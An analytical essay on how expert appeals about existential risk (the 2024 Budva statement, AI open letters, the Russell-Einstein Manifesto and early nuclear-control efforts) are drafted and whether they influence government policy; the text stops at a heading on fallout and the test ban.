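# Expert appeals to governments on existential risk: what they achieve and how they are received

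## What these appeals are and how their effects can be judged

An expert appeal is a public statement in which people or organizations that claim special knowledge or standing ask governments to act on a danger to humanity as a whole. Scientists have issued such appeals since the first atomic bombs, and the Russell-Einstein Manifesto of 1955, on nuclear weapons, is still the best known. Academies, conferences and retired heads of government have since published others, on subjects including climate change, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence. It is fairly easy to find out whether anyone noticed an appeal, but much harder to find out whether it changed what a government did, and a small, recent and little-known appeal shows why.

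### The Budva appeal

On 30 and 31 May 2024 a group of mostly philosophers and bioethicists met in Budva, Montenegro, for a conference called "Existential Threats and Other Disasters: How Should We Address Them?" The Center for the Study of Bioethics in Belgrade organised it with the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, and Oxford University's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. Montenegro's health minister, the Australian ambassador and the deputy head of the British mission attended the opening ceremony. The organiser and the UNESCO Chair in Bioethics, which reported on two of the talks, both date the conference to 2024. *Preventing Existential Risks and Other Disasters* (Singer, Rakić and colleagues, 2025), the introduction to a journal issue that grew out of the meeting, mistakenly dates it to May 2025, although the journal published that introduction on 10 March 2025.

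In a column published in the Oman Observer as *Will we survive the next 100 years?* (2024), the Princeton philosopher Peter Singer described how the appeal began. Near the end of the last session, some of those present felt that the matters they had been discussing were so serious and so neglected that they should try to bring them to the attention of the public and governments. They talked over the general tenor of a statement and nominated a small group, including Singer, to draft it.

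The drafters wrote that humanity faces serious risks to its survival and that people create most of them, some deliberately, like bioterrorism, and others unintentionally, like climate change or an artificial superintelligence whose goals do not match human values. They complained that governments treat none of these risks with the urgency they deserve. In support, they cited two figures from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, which puts the chance that humanity will not survive the next hundred years at about one in six and says the world spends less than 0.001 per cent of its GDP on reducing that risk.

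They asked governments and international organisations to recognise these risks and act on them, and asked governments to work together. They wanted rich countries to commit "significant resources" to finding the best ways to make extinction less likely, but did not specify an amount. Singer's column cited a figure Ord had suggested elsewhere, 1 per cent of world GDP, and Singer thought it would be hard to call that too much. World output is somewhat over $100 trillion a year, so meeting Ord's target would mean raising spending from about $1 billion, Ord's estimate of the current level, to about $1 trillion.

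Singer's column, and the journal introduction after it, also mention the United Nations and The Elders, a group of former world leaders, but the appeal cannot have prompted either body's interest in extinction risk. Singer was relaying a remark by Ord, who welcomed the growing interest in the subject and gave as examples the UN Secretary-General's 2021 report and the subject's place on The Elders' agenda. Ord had already pointed to both bodies in a talk on 4 February 2024, almost four months before the Budva meeting.

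The Budva conference and its appeal left some trace in the press and in an academic journal. Project Syndicate, which sells columns to newspapers around the world, published Singer's piece on 7 August 2024. The Oman Observer, the Bangkok Post and The Japan Times (2024) reprinted it, and Data Noticias (2024) ran it in Spanish. The *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies* devoted an issue to the conference, with ten pieces including the introduction, one of them about the harm of presenting ethical problems as existential threats. A second conference followed in Paris in June 2026. The organisers promised beforehand that a summary report would compare its conclusions with Budva's. The Paris programme listed Ord among the speakers but included no session for drafting a statement. In its account of the meeting, the Center mentioned neither a new appeal nor any government's answer to the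 old one.

### Existential and global catastrophic risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term in a 2002 essay. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide harm that humanity might survive and recover from.

Singer's column uses an example to distinguish global catastrophic risks from existential ones. Suppose runaway warming makes most of the Earth too hot to live in. Antarctica and the northern edges of Europe, Asia and North America would become habitable, and some people would survive there, perhaps for millennia, until the planet cooled and their descendants could spread across it again. If nothing worse than this can happen, climate change is a global catastrophic risk and not an existential one, even though nearly everyone alive at the time might die. It would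 be an existential risk if it could kill everyone or leave survivors who could never rebuild.

The example fits poorly with the appeal, whose drafters had named climate change among the threats to human survival. They also used Ord's estimates loosely. In *The Precipice*, he put the risk over the next century at 1 in 1,000 for climate change, the same for nuclear war, 1 in 30 for pandemics and 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human aims. These are chances of an existential catastrophe, and extinction is only one type, as Torres points out in an article on AI and human extinction. A permanent collapse of civilisation would also count. Singer and colleagues nevertheless gave Ord's total of one in six as the probability that the species dies out, though his claim was broader.

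Many philosophers think the distinction matters greatly because extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, argued that on many theories of value even a small reduction in existential risk is therefore enormously valuable. Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, object to defining existential risk by the value that would be lost, which they argue ties the whole field to one group's idea of what is valuable. They would rather study how catastrophes happen separately from how bad extinction would be. Their objection has some force for appeals in particular, because a finance minister may want very much to prevent a pandemic that kills a billion people but have no view about the trillions who might never be born.

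Another difficulty for anyone who addresses a government is that a risk that is large over a century can be small over a term of office. If the danger is the same every year, a risk of one in six over a century comes to about 0.18 per cent a year, or just under 1 per cent in a five-year term. In a report on existential risk, the Future of Humanity Institute (2017), an Oxford research group, conceded that such disasters are improbable in any one year but argued that small probabilities accumulate.

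Experts often put both kinds of risk into one list. In October 2026 a study in *The Lancet* named 17 global threats to human health, and Euronews, in *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026), took its headline from the two that could cause human extinction, nuclear war and the malicious use of AI. This mixture matters for judging effects because a government that stockpiles vaccines after an appeal about extinction has acted on a global catastrophic risk but may have done little about the outcome the experts feared most.

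### Who speaks

Appeals also differ in who makes them, and an official has different reasons for listening to each.

People sign open letters as individuals, and their signatures commit no institution to anything. The third *World Scientists' Warning to Humanity*, in 2026, had more than 11,500 validated signatures from 142 countries, according to its organisers' count on its endorsement page, and they planned to present the list to the UN Secretary-General. They accept scientists of any discipline, including graduate students, and everyone signs in a personal capacity. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, also requires people to sign in a personal capacity for a statement on AI and biological risks, and signatories list their employers for identification only. Other letters depend more on the fame of their signatories than on their number, as the Center for AI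 Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* did in 2023.

A conference statement gets its authority from the people who attended, so it matters who was invited. Budva is one example. Another is the consensus statement that AI scientists wrote in Venice at the third meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. According to Futurism, the scientists warned that loss of control over advanced systems could be catastrophic for all of humanity.

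Academies speak as institutions, so their statements are harder to obtain and presumably harder to dismiss. This may be why people who could easily write their own letter still want a statement from an academy. In September 2026, mathematicians pressed Britain's national academy of science to declare an emergency over AI, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'* (2026). Academies do not always appeal to governments. The Pontifical Academy for Life addressed its "Scientists for Peace" appeal to the world's scientists.

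A standing body can publish its judgment of the danger at regular intervals. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has done this since 1947 with its Doomsday Clock, whose hands are closer to midnight when the editors and their advisers think the danger is greater. Unlike a one-time letter, the Clock produces a series of judgments that anyone can compare with events. The drawback is that the people who set it must announce something even in a year when little has changed.

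Finally, former leaders claim authority more from the offices they held than from expertise. The Elders, whom Nelson Mandela brought together in 2007, include former presidents and a former UN Secretary-General. They know how cabinets work and can get a serving minister on the phone, but they no longer control votes or budgets.

The kinds of appeal overlap. The Elders' website carries a declaration about AI and nuclear weapons. Whole paragraphs of it, on educating young people and on a "digital commons" for data about existential threats, also appear in the *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026), which the *Bulletin* hosts. Anyone counting appeals, or how often a phrase appears, has to avoid counting the same text twice.

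### Five levels of effect

"Effect" can mean anything from a newspaper article to a safer world, so it helps to grade results in five steps.

| Level | What belongs there | The Budva appeal, to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Press, public or officials take notice | Reprints of Singer's column, a journal issue, a second conference |
| Official language | An official document or speech takes up the appeal's wording, claims or demands (uptake) | No known case |
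| Political commitment | Governments promise action, without legal force | No known case |
| Binding rule or money | A law, a treaty in force, a budget line | No known case |
| Measured fall in the danger | The risk itself, or a good proxy for it, goes down | No known effect |

Even the evidence in the first row is weaker than it looks. One of the drafters wrote the column, and newspapers that subscribe to Project Syndicate routinely print its columns, so the reprints are weak evidence that editors found the appeal important. The minister and the diplomats in Budva do not belong in the table, because they attended an opening ceremony before the text existed. Andresen and Gulbrandsen, who study environmental organisations and climate agreements, complain that researchers have often confused influence with access, activities or resources, and a photograph with a health minister is an example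 of access. However, the drafters said they wanted attention, and they got a little of it.

The fourth row would be difficult to fill in even if a government had responded. Nobody defined "significant resources", so almost any amount of new spending could be judged either compliant or too small. Spending could at least have been checked against Ord's 1 per cent.

The fifth row has a worse problem, because the risk estimates are too coarse to show the effect of a policy that cut a risk by a fifth. Ord calls his one in six estimate very rough, and he usually rounds the separate risks to the nearest factor of ten. When he reviewed them in February 2024, he judged that climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen, found no clear direction for pandemics and AI, and said that none of the numbers had moved far. Researchers therefore have to use things they can count, such as warheads or asteroids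 found, and argue that changes in the count reflect changes in the danger.

Political scientists have graded results in this way before. In *The Power of Human Rights*, Risse, Ropp and Sikkink noted that few scholars had yet demonstrated the actual impact of international norms on domestic politics, then traced the stages governments went through as those norms changed what they did at home. Governments need not reach the five levels in order. A parliament may pass a law without first adopting the experts' language, and a head of government may sign a declaration without changing the budget.

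### Why effect is hard to establish

Betsill and Corell (2001), in *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, proposed that influence occurs when an organisation intentionally transmits information that alters what negotiators do. This definition carries over well to appeals. In later work they made explicit that the process and the outcome must differ from what would have occurred otherwise. For an appeal, this counterfactual is what governments would have done had nobody made it, which nobody can observe. We cannot observe 2024 without the Budva statement, for example. Appeals are also not distributed at random across dangers and years, as treatments are in a drug trial, so simply comparing dangers that drew an appeal with dangers that did not will mislead.

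One reason is that people who want to be heard speak when governments are about to meet. The Elders published their open letter in February 2024, in the run-up to the Munich Security Conference and during preparations for that September's UN Summit of the Future (The National, 2024). Their requests included the conclusion of a pandemic treaty that states were already negotiating. This timing is sensible, but it means that some official action will probably follow such a letter even if no minister reads it.

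Appeals and policies can also result from the same event. In Ord's chronology of AI, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, prominent researchers signed a one-sentence warning about extinction in May 2023, and the American and British governments took a series of steps on AI safety that October and November. ChatGPT may have alarmed both the scientists and the ministers, and the United States had intervened in the technology even before its release. An account that starts with the warning omits both events and makes the warning look like the cause of the later government steps. The warning may still have contributed to them, but the order of events can't show whether it did.

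Selective memory can also distort judgments of whether appeals work. Suppose that experts publish a hundred appeals and that governments later act against ten of the dangers for unrelated reasons. If people remember only those ten appeals, every appeal they can name was followed by a success, though none of them caused it. The Russell-Einstein Manifesto is far better known than the Budva statement, and a sample of famous cases will make appeals in general look more effective than they are. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing cases before looking at the outcomes and including the forgotten ones.

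The people involved misremember too. Downie (2020), in *Three Ways to Understand State Actors in International Negotiations*, interviewed participants in Clinton-era American climate diplomacy and checked each account against those of colleagues, earlier histories and the archives, because people in such interviews may exaggerate their own part. The organisers of the Budva conference got its year wrong within ten months of holding it. That mistake was harmless, but a wrong date can undermine an argument about causes.

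### What would count as evidence

The usual method for a single case is process tracing, which tests a causal claim by checking the order of events and the documents that link them. Betsill and Corell recommend using it together with counterfactual analysis. Greenspan, in notes on their article for a course at MIT, says the particular merit of process tracing is that it requires several kinds of source: original documents, later accounts, interviews and the researcher's own observation.

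Suppose that a European government doubled its spending on pandemic defence in 2025 and that somebody credited the Budva statement. For the claim to be true, an official must have read the statement or Singer's column and put it in a briefing, a minister must have changed the budget request as a result, and the treasury must have agreed. Each step should have left a written record, such as an email, a briefing note, two successive drafts of the request or the minutes of a meeting. The researcher checks the dates first. If the ministry had settled its request before the statement existed, the claim is false. Methodologists call this a hoop test. The claim has to pass it, but passing proves little, since thousands of other documents also came before the budget. Stronger evidence, known as a smoking gun, would be a draft in which the figure changes, with a note in the margin that cites the appeal.

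The same researcher must consider other explanations just as seriously. An inquiry into Covid-19 might have reported that spring, or a neighbouring country might have raised its own spending first. To estimate what would have happened without the appeal, the researcher can look at the ministry's earlier spending plans and at spending by similar governments that never encountered the appeal. If those governments also doubled their budgets, Budva had little effect.

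Uptake is the easiest link to check, but it is also easy to read too much into it. The phrase "existential risk" in a 2025 speech is not evidence that the speaker drew on Budva, because the phrase had been in circulation for more than twenty years. Unusual wording is better evidence, and a quotation that names its source is better still. Ord reports that a British prime minister quoted *The Precipice* in a speech to the UN. That quotation shows only that someone in Downing Street had read at least part of the book. Finding out whether any policy changed would require checking budgets and legislation.

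Defenders of appeals can reasonably reply that it is a mistake to look for the effects of a single statement. Ord expects norms about existential risk to form over decades, and on that view a statement like Budva's is one of hundreds of small contributions, each too small to trace in an archive. That could be true, and the lack of a known result after two and a half years does not refute it. But the same reply would defend any appeal, even a useless one, unless somebody can show that the contributions add up. The evidence would be officials who first met the idea in such a text and carried it into their work, or later documents that cite the earlier ones. It would be easy to start with Budva, because a minister and two diplomats sat through the opening ceremony and an interviewer could ask them what they did next.

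## What the texts say and what they are meant to do

The Budva drafters left "significant resources" undefined, and several far more famous appeals are just as vague. In five of them, published between 1955 and 2025, experts made different choices about how to define the danger, who should speak and to whom, and what to ask for and by when.

In *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, Russell and Einstein (1955) and nine other signers warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. *1992 World Scientists' Warning to Humanity* (Kendall, 1992) is about the environment. Henry Kendall, a physicist who chaired the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, wrote it on behalf of some 1,700 scientists, including most Nobel laureates in the sciences. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (May 2023) is a single sentence. The Future of Life Institute, an American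 nonprofit, published *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership* jointly with The Elders in February 2024. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* followed in October 2025 and concerns AI that would greatly outperform every human at practically every mental task.

| Text | Danger | Ground of authority | Addressee | Demand | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Einstein's manifesto, 1955 | War with hydrogen bombs, which could end the human race | Signers speak "as human beings" but rely on expert knowledge | Governments, through a resolution for scientists and the public to endorse | Acknowledge publicly that a world war cannot serve their purposes; settle all disputes peacefully | None |
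| Kendall's warning, 1992 | Damage to air, water, oceans, soil, forests and species, leading to "vast human misery" | Senior scientists | All humanity | Act on environmental damage, resources, population, poverty and the equality of the sexes | "One or a few decades" |
| Center for AI Safety's sentence, 2023 | Human extinction from AI | AI researchers, company heads and other public figures | Nobody named | Treat the risk as a global priority | None |
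| The Elders' and the Future of Life Institute's letter, 2024 | Climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI | Former leaders, with scientists and public figures | World leaders and candidates for office | Follow five principles of leadership; act in four policy areas | None, but a UN summit as the occasion |
| Future of Life Institute's statement, 2025 | In the preamble only: harms from unemployment to extinction | Scientists and public figures of left and right | Nobody named | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | None |

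Only Russell's group and The Elders addressed governments directly. Kendall asked for help from scientists, business leaders, religious leaders and the world's peoples. He described governments as "reluctant" and wrote that a great movement would have to convince them. A prohibition on superintelligence would need a legislature or a treaty, but the signers of the 2025 statement did not specify which. If an appeal has no specific addressee, no one in particular has to respond, and researchers have no obvious ministry in which to look for its effects.

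The appeals also warn of disasters of different sizes. Russell and Einstein distinguished a global catastrophe from an existential one almost half a century before Bostrom's essay. They wrote that the world might recover within a few centuries if everyone in London, New York and Moscow died, but that radioactive dust from many hydrogen bombs might kill everyone. Kendall feared misery and irreversible damage to the planet but did not predict extinction. The Elders called all four of the dangers they listed existential threats and wrote that some of them endanger the existence of life on Earth, without saying which.

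Only Kendall set a time limit. In 1992 he gave humanity "one or a few decades" before it would lose the chance to avert the dangers he described. Depending on how that phrase is read, the time ran out in 2002 or may not have run out yet. The Elders cited the upcoming UN Summit of the Future as a reason to change course but did not ask leaders to finish anything by then.

### Speaking as prophets

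Russell and Einstein asked readers to forget nationality and creed, and claimed to speak only as members of a species. But their argument relies on expert opinion. They reported that the best authorities all agreed the human race might end. They also said they had found no sign that politics influenced these experts' views, and that "the men who know most are the most gloomy".

Lynda Walsh, a scholar of rhetoric, argues in *Scientists as Prophets* (2013) that science advisers have become society's prophets. She means that they have a flexible kind of charismatic authority whose function is to manufacture certainty, not that they want to replace religion with science. She traces this role from the Delphic oracle to Robert Oppenheimer, Rachel Carson and today's climate scientists.

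The word "certainty" applies to what these texts say people should do more than to what they predict. Russell and Einstein admitted that no expert called the worst outcome certain, yet they offered only two choices, ending the human race or renouncing war. Kendall wrote that forecasts of global warming ranged from tolerable to very severe, yet he declared that uncertainty could not excuse delay. Walsh's idea fits these two texts well. It fits the 2023 sentence less well, because that sentence contains no story and no call to repent, and gets nearly all its force from the names of its signatories.

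### What drafters hope to achieve

Drafters may want to inform readers, show that experts agree, make it safe for others to speak out, recruit supporters, give officials language to use, or get a specific measure adopted. Organisers often explain their aims. These explanations are partly publicity, but they are better evidence of purpose than guesses based on the text's wording.

Russell's main aim was to inform. On 23 December 1954 he described the likely results of nuclear war in a BBC broadcast, "Man's Peril". According to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, he thought an authoritative statement of scientific opinion would be a modest but crucial first step towards averting it. The manifesto therefore contains a good deal of physics for so short a text. The signers believed the public still pictured only ruined cities. They explained that a bomb 2,500 times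 as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, if it exploded near the ground or under water, would throw radioactive particles into the upper air that would come down as dust or rain. Such dust had already harmed Japanese fishermen after the test at Bikini.

The Center for AI Safety gave other reasons for its sentence. According to its preamble, experts were already discussing AI's risks but found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe ones. The organisers wanted to open up discussion and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take those risks seriously. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Without that, a worried researcher who expects colleagues to laugh will keep quiet, and her silence helps to convince the next worried researcher that nobody else is concerned. A public list of names can break this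 cycle. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, gave the New York Times a similar account, calling the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had shared their fears only in private (Roose 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*).

The Future of Life Institute reused this formula in its 2025 statement on superintelligence. In the preamble, the institute also promises to create common knowledge of "the growing number of experts and public figures", which is the center's exact wording, but here they are people who "oppose a rush to superintelligence". The institute also wanted many signatories, and its website shows 134,015 signatures for the statement, compared with 2,672 for the letter it published with The Elders.

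The Elders also wanted to recruit supporters, but of a different kind. On the day of publication, The Elders (2024) announced that they would spend the coming months building a coalition from politics, civil society, science, philanthropy and activism, and would press decision-makers to work together. *What is long-view leadership and why are Elders calling for it?* reports more than 150 prominent signers from nearly 60 countries. Ban Ki-moon, the former UN Secretary-General, says there that the range of signers makes their shared concern clear. A signer such as a former president of Mongolia may help show that range more than another thousand members of the public would.

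Two of the texts are well suited to giving officials words to use, although none of the organisers said that this was their aim. In their draft resolution, Russell and Einstein first urged governments to "acknowledge publicly" that a world war could not further their aims, and a speech would have met that part of the demand. The Elders offered a slogan, "long-view leadership", and principles such as thinking beyond short-term political cycles, which any candidate for office could repeat without giving anything up. Governments could therefore have adopted the language of both appeals without changing policy.

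Winning a named measure is the hardest aim to combine with the others. The Elders' request for a pandemic treaty came close to naming one, but they put it beside much looser requests, such as building "the global governance needed to make AI a force for good". The 2025 statement makes a single demand, and its organisers had to decide how much of it to spell out.

### A wide coalition or a precise demand

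Each detail in a text gives somebody a reason not to sign it, and several hundred signers cannot record their reservations in footnotes. The 1955 text had only eleven signers and still needed three footnotes. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a Communist, wanted it to renounce war only "as a means of settling differences between States", which would leave revolutions and civil wars out of the pledge. He also wanted any limits on national sovereignty to be agreed by all and in the interests of all. The American geneticist Hermann Muller accepted a reduction of armaments only if it was balanced and covered every kind of weapon.

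Hendrycks solved the problem by leaving measures out. He told Roose that he had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that dilutes the message, and that a short text could unite experts who disagreed about the nature of the risks or the remedies. Adding measures can lose many signers. Suppose there are a thousand possible signers, 80 per cent of them accept any given measure, and their opinions on one measure are unrelated to their opinions on the next. If people sign only when they accept every measure, a text with one measure gets 800 signatures, a text with five gets about 330, and a text with thirty gets about one. Real opinions cluster, and people do sign texts with which they partly disagree, so the true losses would be smaller but still considerable.

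More than 350 people had signed the one-sentence 2023 statement when it appeared, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published a more specific letter, which called on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Roose noted that few people at the leading laboratories signed that letter. The most obvious explanation is the difference in wording, since the heads of these companies would have been asking themselves to stop work, but timing may also have mattered. The pause letter may have made it easier to sign a second text, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's most respected researchers, left Google between the two so that he could speak freely.

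The short sentence left room for misunderstanding. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it, but two days after publication he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not actually think AI could cause human extinction. He had read the sentence as putting AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear war, and the headlines about extinction surprised him. If a careful reader can misunderstand 22 words that he has endorsed, a long list of names is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. The sentence is also weak as a demand, because almost any government can claim that it treats AI risk as a priority, and nobody can prove it wrong. The pause letter, though unpopular in the laboratories, made a request that everyone could see the companies refuse.

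The organisers of the 2025 statement sought both a specific policy measure and a broad range of signers. Their launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026; their website now dates it to March 2026), lists Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, as well as evangelical leaders, actors and five Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signers the broadest group ever to endorse an open letter on AI safety. Yet none of the three company heads who signed in 2023 is among the prominent names in the announcement. The coalition became broader politically but probably narrower within the industry, so breadth is not a single quantity that organisers can simply trade for precision.

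The coalition could stay so wide because the demand left so much open. The signers did not say who would enforce the prohibition, how to recognise a scientific consensus or what share of the public would count as "strong public buy-in". The definition of superintelligence also varies. In the preamble, it means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but in Hardin's announcement it needs to outperform them only at "most" such tasks, a threshold that developers would reach much sooner. Among the signers quoted in the announcement, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, says that experts want to ban superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and merely requires adequate safety measures. Journalists preferred to call it a ban, as in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry,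 Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Tegmark also told Agence France-Presse that one could oppose superintelligence and still support more powerful AI tools, for example to cure cancer, according to Proto Thema's *Hundreds of scientists, politicians and celebrities call for a halt* (2025).

Critics and supporters immediately argued about whether such vagueness is acceptable. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), collects much of the exchange. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that any workable version of the policy would be unpleasant to sign, because enforcing it would take a global body with practically unchecked power. The safety condition troubled him most, because he could not see how existing research would continue under it. He said he would have kept quiet about a plain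 statement that nobody should ever build superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, who had assumed that the drafters added the condition as a compromise to win over people like Ball.

The blogger Scott Alexander defended vague statements of intent, arguing that people first establish that many of them care and then work out plans. Tegmark compared the statement with early calls to ban child labour, which campaigners made before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour laws are far easier to put into practice.

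Alexander is right about the usual order of events, because few laws begin as finished drafts. Tegmark's comparison is weaker. A parliament that sets the working age too low can raise it a year later, but the people who most fear superintelligence believe that one mistake could be final. On their view, somebody has to define the threshold before a company crosses it. A statement without a definition can still help build support for a prohibition, but officials would have to write nearly all of the policy.

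Precise texts also cause problems, some of them years later. The Union of Concerned Scientists still hosts Kendall's warning, but under a notice that calls parts of it "deeply problematic". The union now objects that the text centres on population growth and gives only cursory attention to consumption in rich countries, although Kendall did write that developed nations must greatly reduce their overconsumption. Mowshowitz sees a similar problem with the pause letter. He declined to sign it but was at first glad that it existed. He now thinks he was wrong to be glad, because opponents have used the letter for years to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI. This is one commentator's impression, and he offers no measurements to support it.

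### Why people signed the pause letter

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two computer science students at MIT, asked signers of the pause letter why they had signed it. They reported the answers in *Why They're Worried* (2023), a course paper that was not peer reviewed. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signers whose addresses were public and to nearly every early signer connected with MIT, and received 37 contributions. They interviewed 21 of the signers, and others answered on one of two online forms. The interviewees lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads, and all of them approved how the paper represents them.

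Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and an anonymous signer had not read the whole text. Benjamin Rosman, a professor of robotics and AI in Johannesburg, gave a more typical account. He said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, so he had weighed it up and found that on average it matched his beliefs.

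These signatories saw the pause mainly as a way to get attention, some from developers, others from regulators, and many from the public. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious in a race that none of them could leave on its own. The roboticist Alan Winfield said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Joe Kwon, who works on making AI models behave as expected in unfamiliar situations, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks and to proposed rules, even if the moratorium failed.

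The sample is small, and the authors admit that it is biased, because respondents chose to take part and MIT was heavily represented among the people approached. Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May 2023, when the letter was already famous and no major laboratory had paused, so signers may have remembered their expectations as lower than they had been. But they had little reason to invent disagreements with a text they had signed, so their accounts of those disagreements are more convincing.

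The interviews also suggest that an official could safely have inferred only limited agreement from the list of signatures. Even the number of signatures is uncertain, since Struckman and Kupiec put it at more than 50,000 within two months, while the Future of Life Institute's own page now shows 31,810. Every signer they heard from thought that AI development was moving too fast, and none would have left it entirely to the market, but beyond that they wanted very different things. James Koppel, a software researcher who feared extinction, opposed building anything more powerful than GPT-4, even if the chance of disaster was only 1 per cent. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop its work, and asked instead for the power to inspect how companies train their models and on what data.

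## Case histories: nuclear weapons

Experts have appealed to governments about nuclear weapons for longer than about any other man-made danger to humanity. Historians can now read many of the official papers from the early decades, so they can check what officials did with an appeal as well as what its signers hoped for. The four episodes below, which took place between 1945 and 2011, start with a petition that the American president probably never saw and end with a treaty that limited the world's two largest arsenals.

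| Episode | Who appealed | Demand | Official response | Highest level of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franck Report and Szilard petition, 1945; plans for control, 1946 | 7 and 70 scientists | No surprise atomic attack on Japan; international control | Bombing went ahead; the UN debated a control plan, which failed | None on the bombing; political commitment on control |
| Russell-Einstein Manifesto, 1955; Pugwash, from 1957; Pauling's petition, 1957–58 | 11 signers; 22 scientists at the first conference; about 11,000 scientists | Renounce war; stop nuclear tests | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Binding rule and less fallout, but historians dispute the experts' share |
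| Nuclear winter studies, 1983 | 5 scientists, with support from biologists | Cut arsenals below the level that could wreck the climate | A Pentagon report in 1985 that defended existing policy | Official language, and perhaps some influence in Moscow |
| *Wall Street Journal* article, 2007 | 4 former officials | A world without nuclear weapons, with practical steps towards it | Obama's Prague speech, 2009; New START, 2010 | Political commitment, with a smaller part in the treaty |

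### Chicago's warnings and the plan for international control

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the project that built the first atomic bombs, wrote a report on the political consequences of their work. The physicist James Franck chaired the group. They advised against a surprise attack on Japan and proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. They argued largely from American interests. They expected other countries to master the science soon. They also thought a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control and set off an arms race in which crowded American cities would be easy targets.

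The Franck Report is dated 11 June, ten days after the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the bomb, had recommended using it without warning. The report could therefore have mattered only by changing officials' minds. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, delivered it to the war secretary's office with a note objecting that Franck's group had ignored the lives the bomb might save. On 16 June Compton and three other senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised the committee that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and the committee stood by its recommendation.

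Leo Szilard, one of the seven members of Franck's committee, then collected signatures for a petition to Truman. Seventy scientists signed the version of 17 July, which asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard sent the petition through official channels, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, held it until 1 August. A week earlier, on 25 July, the army had issued the order to drop the bomb. The historian Barton Bernstein has argued that American leaders never seriously looked for a way to avoid using it. If he is right, delivering the petition sooner would probably have made no difference.

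The scientists had more success after the war. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly's first resolution set up a commission on atomic energy, whose tasks included proposing how to eliminate atomic weapons. In March an American panel on which Oppenheimer was the leading scientist produced the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. It recommended that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. Any such plant in national hands would then be a violation, so inspectors would not have to work out what its owners intended. Nine months after Franck's group had asked for international control, a detailed plan for it was on its way to becoming American policy.

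The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the UN on 14 June. He told the delegates that they had come "to make a choice between the quick and the dead", a line that Lewis-Jones (2025) uses as an epigraph in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*. Under Baruch's plan, no country could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would keep its bombs until the control system worked. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come first. In December ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

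Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008), doubt that either side was ready for international control. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. Revelations in early 1946 about Soviet atomic spying made it harder for Truman to share anything. If Craig and Radchenko are right, the scientists got their proposal onto the diplomatic agenda but had almost no influence over the two men who could accept it.

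The same scientists did succeed in winning civilian control of atomic energy in the United States. In late 1945 they organised against a bill that would have given the military a large role, and they lobbied Congress for a civilian commission. Truman signed the law that created one in August 1946. The historian Alice Kimball Smith describes the campaign in detail in *A Peril and a Hope* (1965). The campaign had a specific bill to oppose and a legislature to lobby, neither of which existed for international control. But the new commission built the bombs, and civilian control did not slow the growth of the arsenal.

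### Fallout and the test ban

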